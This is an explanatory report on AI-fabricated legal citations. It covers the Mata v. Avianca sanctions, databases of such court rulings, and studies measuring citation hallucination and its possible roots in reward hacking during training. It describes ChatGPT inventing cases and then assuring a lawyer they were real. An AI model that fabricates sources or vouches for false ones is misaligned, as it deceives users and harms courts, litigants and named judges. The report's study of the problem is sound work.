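# Fabricated citations and the oversight of claims that are cheap to check

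## How an invented citation reaches a court

A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist, or one whose name and number belong to different sources. Judges began to see them regularly in 2023, after lawyers and people representing themselves started drafting court papers with ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings on material invented by AI, listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and has since passed two thousand. Looking up a case usually takes a few minutes and often costs nothing. Yet fabricated citations still reached the courts, sometimes after several people whose job included catching them had missed them. This makes court filings an unusually clear place to study how people oversee AI output.

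### What a citation is for

A legal citation shows where to find a court's decision. *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (Dingledy, 2024) explains the parts of a citation using *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). The case name identifies the parties. "U.S." stands for United States Reports, the series of books, or "reporter", that prints the Supreme Court's decisions. The volume is 347, the case begins on page 483, and the decision was made in 1954. A citation to a lower court's decision also names the court, as in UHD Library's example, *Curry v. State*, 228 S.W.3d 292 (Tex. App.—Waco 2007). A second page number, if included, gives the location of a particular passage.

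Courts in common-law countries need citations because earlier decisions are part of the law. According to *Stare decisis*, a glossary entry from ICLR, the body that reports English cases, a decision binds every lower court, and it binds courts of equal standing unless there is good reason to depart from it.

A New York ruling from 2014 shows how much can depend on one earlier case. George Ireland sued American Airlines almost three years after his plane ran off a runway in Jamaica. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, allows two years. Ireland argued that the airline's bankruptcy had extended his deadline. A New York trial court had accepted nearly the same argument in 1996, in *New Pentax Film*, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, had assumed it was right. Ross (2014), in *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al*,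 still dismissed the suit. The judge, in Brooklyn, had to follow the Second Circuit rather than the Eighth, and the Second Circuit had held in 1998 that the two-year limit cannot be tolled, or paused.

After that, anyone who wanted to argue the opposite in New York badly needed a supporting case, and few real ones existed.

### How a chatbot makes one up

In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison describes chatbots as conversation simulators that produce the statistically most likely continuation of a text, and gives this as the reason they will also confirm that cases they invented are real. Citations are easy to produce this way because their form is rigid and each part narrows down the next. After a sentence about an appeals court, a bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention, a likely continuation is a surname, "v.",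 an airline, a volume of the Federal Reporter, a page and a year, all of which a program can generate without looking anything up.

One invented citation was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series does contain decisions from 2019, but page 1339 falls in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts on page 1291 and comes from a different court, the D.C. Circuit. Other citations the chatbot invented in the same session include parts of real ones. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court case at 516 U.S. 217, but the chatbot placed it at 516 F.3d 1237. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but the chatbot gave 330 B.R. 466. Both have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter. Two examples don't prove much about the mechanism, but they look like partial recall of real citations. Research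 tools that search a database before answering still make some errors of this kind.

### Mata v. Avianca

*Varghese* became notorious through Roberto Mata's suit against Avianca. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The suit reached federal court in Manhattan in February 2022, and in January 2023 the airline asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss it, arguing that the Convention's two-year time limit had expired. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts what followed almost day by day.

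Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with some thirty years of practice at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, was handling the case. He was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz did the work. The firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he knew from press articles and his college-aged children. He explained in a sworn declaration that he had taken it for a highly sophisticated search engine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reprints the declaration at length.

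He first instructed the chatbot to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy tolled the deadline, instead of asking whether it did. The answer cited no cases, so he asked for some, then for "specific holdings", then for more. Each time the chatbot generated summaries or excerpts, never a full opinion.

The resulting filing, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), went to the court on 1 March 2023. It began the bankruptcy argument with *Varghese* and a quotation of well over two hundred words, in which the Eleventh Circuit supposedly agreed with every point Mata needed. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true, but he had read the document for flow and grammar without opening any of the cases it cited.

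Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not stand for what Mata's side claimed. They named seven missing decisions. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and told himself that the cases might be unpublished, on appeal, or hard to access. He testified that he had also looked for *Varghese* and could not find it, but his testimony leaves open whether he looked before the March filing or only before the next one.

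The court ran its own search, which also failed, and on 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. He got an extra week by writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. The copies arrived on 25 April. Schwartz had found two of the nine on Fastcase and had failed to find *Zicherman*. For the other six he had gone back to ChatGPT, and Willison noticed that five of the exhibits were scanned screenshots with a button from the chatbot's interface still visible.

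Reading the invented opinions was enough to show that something was wrong. *Varghese* starts as Susan Varghese's claim over a death, turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish". Avianca's lawyers searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for the two supposed appeals-court decisions and PACER, the federal courts' docket system, for the docket numbers, which belonged to other cases. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

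Schwartz made the admission on 25 May, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, the penalties a court imposes for a breach of duty. In *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) listed six nonexistent cases and took the blame for not confirming them. He attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had it.

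On 22 June, Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a single $5,000 penalty jointly on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named on an invented opinion. That day he also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. The bad faith lay largely in what the lawyers did after others had raised doubts. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

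### The two checks

Someone who doubts a citation can check it in two ways. An existence check means looking up whether the source exists under the name and number given. A support check means reading the source to see whether it contains the quotation or backs the statement the filer cites it for.

The March filing quoted *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 (1999), on Congress's reasons for adopting the Montreal Convention. For the existence check, a reader types "525 U.S. 155" into the case-law search on Google Scholar or the citation field on CourtListener, both free, and compares the name that comes up with the name in the brief. *El Al* passes because it is a real Supreme Court decision with that citation. For the support check, the reader opens the opinion and searches for the quoted words, which are not in it. The reader might also notice that the Court decided the case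 in January 1999, before the Convention, which dates from May of that year.

Quotations are the easy part of a support check because a text search can verify them. Checking whether a real decision supports a proposition takes reading and some legal knowledge, and in close cases it becomes ordinary legal argument. A lawyer who cited *New Pentax Film* for the view that bankruptcy can extend the deadline would have described it correctly, but Ross still had to explain why it no longer controlled the question. Most of the failures in *Mata* were not close cases. For example, *In re Rimstat*, one of the real cases cited inside *Varghese*, concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay.

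Schwartz had verified on Fastcase that two of his cases existed, but neither supported the point he cited it for. Castel found only two authorities in the filing that did, one of them only in part. A real source cited for a point it does not support is a misrepresented authority, and looking up names and numbers will not expose it.

Counts for the case vary, partly because people count different things. The judge and Schwartz both list six invented decisions, and *Zicherman*, a real case name with the wrong citation number, makes a seventh. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, gives nine, but that is the number of decisions the court asked to see, and two of those were real. Charlotin records ten fabricated and seven misrepresented.

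A claim is cheap to check if finding out whether it is true takes little effort or money compared with the harm it would do if false. In *Mata*, checking would have taken a handful of lookups. Schwartz conceded in his declaration that a bar association library would have had the paid databases, and at the sanctions hearing two days later he testified that he knew of free sites where one could enter a citation. The harms Castel listed included the opponent's wasted money, the court's wasted time, the client's lost chance to argue from real precedent and damage to the reputations of the judges whose names the chatbot had used. He also warned that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt that it was authentic. Claims that a case exists are nearly always cheap to check. Claims about what it supports usually are too, though checking them takes more work when the opinion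 is long or the point is subtle.

### Who could have checked

Up to six people stand between a chatbot's draft and a ruling that relies on it.

| Possible checker, in order | What happened in *Mata* |
|---|---|
| Drafter | Schwartz looked for *Varghese*, did not find it, and told nobody |
| Signing lawyer | LoDuca read for style and opened no cases |
| Co-counsel (other lawyers for the same party) | There were none; LoDuca was the only attorney of record |
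| Opponent | Avianca's lawyers searched by name and citation, and reported the gaps within two weeks |
| Law clerk (the judge's legal assistant) | The court searched and failed to find several cases; the order does not separate clerk from judge |
| Judge | Castel demanded copies, examined them, and put questions to the Eleventh Circuit's clerk |

An invented citation causes more work and expense the later someone finds it. A drafter who finds one deletes it. By the time a judge finds it, the opposing party has already paid for a search, and the court then holds hearings.

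The chain is shorter for a self-represented litigant, who both drafts and signs the filing and has no colleague to read the draft. Some of these cases came before the ruling in *Mata*. In May 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of Mr Nash, who had no lawyer, after finding that authorities he cited were fictitious. The judges suspected, but were not sure, that he had used something like ChatGPT.

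An invented case can remain a danger after a judge has spotted it. Castel attached the false *Varghese* opinion to his order as an exhibit, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its full text and added working links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within days. At least one judge has since cited invented cases too.

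### Why courts make a good test

Fabricated citations are easier to study than most AI errors. Anyone can look up 925 F.3d 1339 and see whether *Varghese* is there. Responsibility is also clear, at least on paper. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper, lawyer or not, certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal contentions rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A law firm is ordinarily held jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. When the inquiry falls short, a judge often describes the failure in a public ruling that names the people involved. But the public record includes only the filings in which somebody noticed the fabrication and a court reported it, a large gap that UNC Law Library calls somewhat chilling.

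Oversight of AI will rarely have better conditions than these. *Mata* made the risk famous throughout the legal profession, yet court filings continued to cite invented authorities. Rodriguez treats the case as a cautionary tale that failed to deter, and points out that lawyers, whose training should prevent false statements of law, submitted a significant number of the later filings. Schwartz could plead that he had never heard of a chatbot making up a case, but that excuse soon became less credible. The case leaves open how to get people to make a check that they already know how to make and have certified they made.

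## What the case records show and what they miss

Most of what anyone knows about the spread of fabricated citations in court comes from a list that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) recounts that Charlotin had been discussing the limits of language models in law and realised how little data there was on the material they invent. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases. The list is good evidence that the problem is real and has lasted, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or whether filers are getting more careful.

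### What counts as an entry

Charlotin records rulings rather than filings. He includes a decision if the court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than a passing way and finds, or implies, that a party relied on material an AI tool made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use, as exceptions that he describes as judgment calls. He warns that he does not track every fake citation, which would be a larger set.

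For each decision he notes the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the outcome and any monetary penalty. He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources, and counts each kind. For example, the entry for a lawyer whom the Oklahoma Supreme Court publicly reprimanded on 27 May 2026 lists ChatGPT as the tool, with four fabricated cases and one misrepresented case.

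The 50 newest entries at the end of that month, for decisions dated 19 to 29 May, give a sense of the typical entry. Thirty involve self-represented litigants and twenty involve lawyers. Only six name a tool; the others have "Implied" or "Unidentified" in that column. Six contain only false quotations or misrepresented authorities, and two have no error coded. Five carry a monetary penalty, from 100 Canadian dollars to 22,749 US dollars. So the headline total does not measure how many citations were fabricated, since a filing often contains several, or how many lawyers were punished.

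The list also depends on who is looking. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. About 20 of those 50 entries credit an outside source, and a single contributor accounts for roughly half of those credits. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries among the 2,184 in the database in mid-October 2026, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get, so American lawyers and litigants may not be any worse than those elsewhere.

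### The growth, and a recent fall

A French news headline from 1 July 2025, which Charlotin links to, put the total at 160. Cronkite News (2025) reported 486 that October. The database reached 1,352 by 25 April 2026. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave a total of 2,203, with 1,264 of them from that year.

For the United States alone, Langham (2026) gives 11 entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July. Some of the increase may come from how Charlotin collected the data. He gathered the 2023 and 2024 decisions after the fact, when fewer people were sending him cases. But a count from before the database existed also points to real growth. In March 2025, The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) reported that a Westlaw search had found eleven opinions in a month. That pace, more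 than 100 a year, was well above Langham's figure of 37 for 2024.

The number of decisions per quarter then stopped growing and began to fall. Around the middle of 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American, in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that growth had looked exponential the previous autumn but had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. By late November, his figures for 2026 were 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the change largely to better models and tools.

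The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise somewhat as he finds more rulings. Subtracting the last three quarters from the November total leaves 1,406 decisions dated before April 2026. The whole database had only 1,352 entries on 25 April, so he must have added at least 54 of those decisions later. A similar delay could close much of the gap between the second and third quarters. It seems less likely to explain the fourth-quarter count, which would end near 200 at its pace up to 23 November. However, that projection uses less than eight weeks of data, and he has had the least time to find the newest rulings.

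In June, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson argued in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that the problem of fabricated citations was not correcting itself. Part of their evidence was a collection of more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, in which the number grew from year to year. The later fall in the count of rulings weakens that evidence, but it doesn't show that the problem is correcting itself, because the number of rulings was never a good measure of whether the error rate was rising or falling.

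### Who the recorded filers are

Charlotin records the type of party but not the size of a law firm. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up firm size for American lawyers. She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved lawyers, federal defenders or paralegals. After she dropped one duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented litigants, she had 114 cases, with court orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the orders, and the dockets where the orders were unclear, to find out which side had filed the document and which firm was responsible. She relied mostly on the firms' websites for their size. Some lawyers had no website, and she sometimes had to guess that they practised alone.

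Some cases involved more than one firm, so the 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices in total. Of these, 90% were small: 65 were solo practices and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35 (31%). The remaining 15 cases, including bankruptcy and probate matters, did not fit either label.

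Pfefferkorn could identify the AI tool in only 34 cases. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and five involved Anthropic's Claude. The common summary that ChatGPT was behind half the cases therefore applies only to those 34. Its confirmed share of the full sample is 16%, and nobody knows what the lawyers in the other 80 cases used. A year later, Vaquill found a similar pattern in 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 117 named a tool, and about 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model.

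The 90% doesn't show that small firms are careless, because the study doesn't compare it with their share of all court filings. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so some of the 90% reflects who practises law. The cases also aren't fully independent. Five lawyers appear in more than one, and a family-court attorney appears in four from a single 30-day period.

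She left out 160 cases from the same download because the filer had no lawyer. Self-represented litigants therefore made up about 58% of the US total, and their share has stayed close to that. Cronkite News reported 189 of 324 US cases (58%) later in October 2025, and Vaquill counted 885 of 1,492 (59%) a year after that. Any rise over these twelve months was very small, although Liu and colleagues write that the share has been rising steadily every year. In the United Kingdom, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers and their firms. It includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones.

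These shares are higher than the share of federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer, but the two are not directly comparable. Cohen-Sasson (2026) reports in *The New Pro Se* that self-represented plaintiffs account for 16.94% of federal civil cases filed since ChatGPT's release, up from 11.33% before it. Charlotin's list also covers state courts, where far more people represent themselves, and it includes defendants. Judges may also be more likely to notice errors by self-represented litigants. Shah and Levy (2026) explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that federal judges already give these cases disproportionate attention, for instance by screening complaints for frivolous claims. A group that gets more scrutiny will have more of its mistakes on record even if it makes them at the same rate. Lee says his own figures do not establish comparative rates of error.

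### How a fabrication stays off the record

A fabricated citation becomes an entry only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds the ruling. The judge won't write about it if the parties settle first, and may instead quietly disregard it and decide the case on other grounds.

Case records include direct evidence that people can fail to notice false citations. In the appeal *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the judges found that roughly half of the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that they asked the government's lawyer at oral argument whether the government should have noticed. UIC Law Library also quotes another court, which called for more diligence in flagging citation errors because they might otherwise go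 undetected and lead to a result the law does not support.

Judges can't be relied on to catch the rest. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal judge in Texas who wrote that her busy division had "scant resources to spare" for finding erroneous AI citations. Judges can also contribute to the problem. For *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026, Charlotin's entry names both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI and records one fabricated case. The case is on the list because an appeals court reversed the judgment, and there would have been no such ruling if the losing party had not appealed.

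Unpublished rulings are another large gap. The Volokh Conspiracy described its eleven opinions as probably the tip of the iceberg, because most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation, according to figures that Shah and Levy cite. Even if judges there caught every fabrication, a researcher in Paris would have great difficulty finding many of the rulings.

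### How recorded cases can triple while the error rate falls

These steps fit into a simple formula:

recorded cases = *F* × *a* × *e* × *d* × *r*

Here *F* is the number of filings and *a* is the share prepared with AI. The error rate, *e*, is the share of AI-assisted filings that still contain a fabricated citation when they reach the court. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that somebody then notices the fabrication, and *r* is the chance that a noticed fabrication ends up in a ruling on Charlotin's list. The database gives only the left-hand side, and a rise in any of the five factors on the right could have increased it.

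Suppose a court system receives 100,000 filings a year. The example takes its figures for the share with AI involvement from Shah and Levy, who ran an AI-text detector on federal complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. According to The Decoder, the detector flagged 3.5% of complaints from 2024 and 10.5% from 2025. The other percentages below are invented. "Share recorded" combines *d* and *r*.

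| | AI-assisted filings | Error rate | Filings with a fabrication | Share recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 3,500 | 4% | 140 | 10% | 14 |
| Year two, if only AI use grows | 10,500 | 4% | 420 | 10% | 42 |
| Year two, if only the error rate grows | 3,500 | 12% | 420 | 10% | 42 |
| Year two, if only detection and recording improve | 3,500 | 4% | 140 | 30% | 42 |
| Year two, if AI use triples, the error rate halves and the share recorded doubles | 10,500 | 2% | 210 | 20% | 42 |

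Recorded cases triple from 14 to 42 in all four versions of year two. In the fourth, each AI-assisted filing is half as likely to contain a fabrication as it was in year one. Courts still receive more fabrications because three times as many filings involve AI, and the number that nobody records rises from 126 to 168. Someone who saw only the recorded cases could not tell whether the profession was getting more careless or more careful.

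The growth in recorded cases through 2025 could have happened without any rise in the error rate. AI use has certainly grown, judges and opponents have probably become more alert since *Mata*, and Charlotin's network probably now finds more of the rulings. For the same reasons, we can't conclude from the growth that penalties fail to deter.

The fall during 2026 is a little more informative. If AI use kept rising, recorded cases could fall only if *e*, *d* or *r* dropped. Charlotin's explanation, better models and tools, would lower the error rate, *e*. The recording rate, *r*, would fall if judges had tired of the subject and stopped writing about it. The detection rate, *d*, would fall if errors shifted from fabricated citations to misrepresented authorities, because somebody has to read the source to find those. Misrepresented authorities already appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters Demir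 cites.

### The missing denominator

Calculating an error rate requires the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That ratio isn't an error rate, because the 955 excludes fabrications that nobody noticed, and the 40 million includes cases in which nobody used AI and cases in which nobody filed a document citing case law. Charlotin also doubts that there are many cases, "all things considered", but we can't tell from his list whether he is right.

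Shah and Levy ran a detector of AI-written text on 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026, drawn at random from a public archive of federal court documents. It flagged one of the 800 filed before chatbots spread, so false alarms seem rare. The flagged share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. These figures measure AI-written prose in one type of document. The detector would probably miss a filer who asked a chatbot for cases and then wrote the text unaided, and a flagged complaint may contain no invented law.

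Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, on how uniform their sentence lengths were, how often they used words typical of AI writing, and how varied their vocabulary was. The threshold for flagging a complaint was set using complaints from before ChatGPT, some of which also scored high. Among later complaints drafted freely rather than on a court's form, the share flagged was 13.9 percentage points higher than that baseline. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, against 3.98 in freely drafted complaints from before ChatGPT, so there was more to check in documents written by the people with the least access to legal databases. The study did not test whether the citations were real.

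Any rough estimate of how many complaints cite invented authorities depends heavily on an unknown rate: how often complaints containing AI-written text do so. Cohen-Sasson's figures imply about 151,000 federal civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' petitions. If 18% of the complaints contain AI-written text, that is about 27,000 complaints. If one in twenty of those cited an invented authority, the federal courts would receive about 1,360 such complaints a year, nearly as many as all the US entries Vaquill has counted since 2023 across every kind of court and document. If the rate were one in five hundred, there would be only 54 a year, and the recorded cases might be most of what exists. The public record doesn't rule out either rate.

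Someone could find out by drawing a random sample of filings, including ones that nobody had complained about, and checking whether every cited source exists. Researchers have done this for references in scientific papers, but nobody seems to have published such a study of court filings. Liu and colleagues' collection can't answer the question because it consists of filings that courts had already flagged and incorporates Charlotin's data.

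The work of Liu and colleagues suggests that a scan of recent filings would need a set of older ones for comparison, because some citations in any large sample will fail an existence check even if no chatbot was involved. To build a test for citation-checking software, they took excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in some of them. The software also found more than ten real typing errors in citations that the original lawyers had missed. Liu and colleagues also point to a 2009 court order that discusses a made-up citation.

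## How often AI tools invent citations, and what training changes

Nobody knows the error rate in court filings, but researchers can test the tools by asking them for citations and looking up each one. In tests published in 2026, the share of invented citations ran from about 1% to more than half, depending on the model, the request and the kind of source. The way developers train and grade models explains part of the problem and gives some idea of which errors further training is likely to remove.

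### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from patterns, so a model can only get them right if the text mentioned them often enough. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

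Citation numbers are just as arbitrary. Nothing about the dispute in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* implies that the decision starts on page 217 of volume 516. Legal writing often repeats the numbers of famous cases but rarely mentions most decisions. A model should therefore be least reliable on obscure cases, which are also the ones a lawyer most needs help finding.

This explains why a model lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to admit that on the second stage of training, post-training, in which developers adjust the model to give better answers, and on the tests developers use to judge progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no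 credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a model could offer one citation that has a 30% chance of being right, or another that has an 80% chance. These are the expected scores:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess with a 30% chance | Guess with an 80% chance | "I don't know" | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
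| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1, for example, the weaker guess scores an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. The penalty must be *t*/(1 − *t*) to make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They want the main tests to adopt penalties like these and state the threshold in the instructions.

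The argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which post-training made models more truthful, so the net effect of post-training on citations has to be measured in experiments.

### What happens when someone asks for sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested three families of openly downloadable models at four stages each, from the end of pretraining to the final release. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. All twelve versions were given the same 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had no genuine source to cite.

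On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or misrepresented source rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end of it. Much of that gap exists because the early versions rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to fabricate or misrepresent a source. OLMo 2, for example, gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers before post-training and in 76.3% at the final stage.

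Naboulsi made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model fixed and changing only the prompt. When post-trained models were asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a bad citation rose from 34% to 74%. In versions without post-training, that share fell from 9% to under 1%. When post-trained models were asked for a longer answer, with no mention of sources, the share was 28 percentage points lower than when they were asked for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also tried telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve versions, 32% of answers to that prompt contained a citation, compared with 68% for the plain question.

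Schwartz, who kept pressing ChatGPT for cases in *Mata*, was using the riskier kind of prompt.

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, but it did not. Naboulsi therefore calls the reward-hacking explanation possible but unproven, since a model that has learned to follow instructions would also produce citations when asked. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. The study also did not include closed commercial models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

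### Eight versions of ChatGPT

The best evidence on ChatGPT's legal citations comes from Liu and colleagues at Princeton. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them on CourtListener and Westlaw.

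They counted only fabricated citations, so their rates leave out misrepresented authorities.

GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Comparing a new model with the best of several older ones biases the test towards finding that the new one is worse, but a fivefold difference is hard to dismiss.

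These rates are per citation, so the risk for a whole document is higher. If each prompt produced one document, the 8,000 citations average about eleven per document. If errors were independent, a document with eleven citations would contain at least one invented case about 96% of the time with GPT-3.5, 13% with the best GPT-4o and 53% with GPT-5.1. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower all three figures, but a lawyer who files an unchecked brief still takes a much bigger risk than the 6.57% rate per citation.

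Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. Lesser-known cases may allow a better-tailored argument, but they take longer to check. They don't seem to explain the rise in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates.

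Tests outside law have found similarly uneven progress. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models, mostly small or cheap ones working without search, for scholarly references. An automated search of three databases found no match for 11.4% of the references from GPT-5-mini, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini also offered fewer than half as many references, so it may have been more selective. Claude Haiku got worse, with the unmatched share rising from 48.8% in version 3.5 to 56.8% in version 4.5. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent works instead of foundational ones, which fits the argument about rarely mentioned facts. The true fabrication rates are probably a little lower, because a second check of 75 unmatched references found that eight were real.

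Programmers face a comparable problem when a model recommends a software package that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they gave. Even the lowest of these rates is slightly above the 3.59% of the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per name but the lowest rate per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

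### Tools that search first

Legal publishers offered a different remedy, retrieval-augmented generation. The tool searches a database for relevant documents, then gives them to the language model along with the user's question. This should help with citation numbers, since the model can copy them from the retrieved text.

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three AI legal research tools in 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool hallucinated in 17% to 33% of its answers. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a legal database.

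These rates are not comparable with the Princeton ones, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers and included any false statement of law or any false claim that a source supported a statement. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking that the case exists would not have caught this error. The researchers point out that a search engine mostly matches wording, while the law that applies also depends on the court and the date. A search for bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention could easily return *New Pentax Film*, which has the relevant wording but no longer controls the question in New York.

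Those products have changed since, so beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 federal appeals court ruling about errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The tool was apparently used after August 2025. The case shows that errors still get through, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often.

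*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten general tools with web search gave as sources. It classed a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the links had probably never existed, although a real page that nobody archived would also count.

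"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for simpler search tools. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler tools. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, though they couldn't inspect either system to confirm this.

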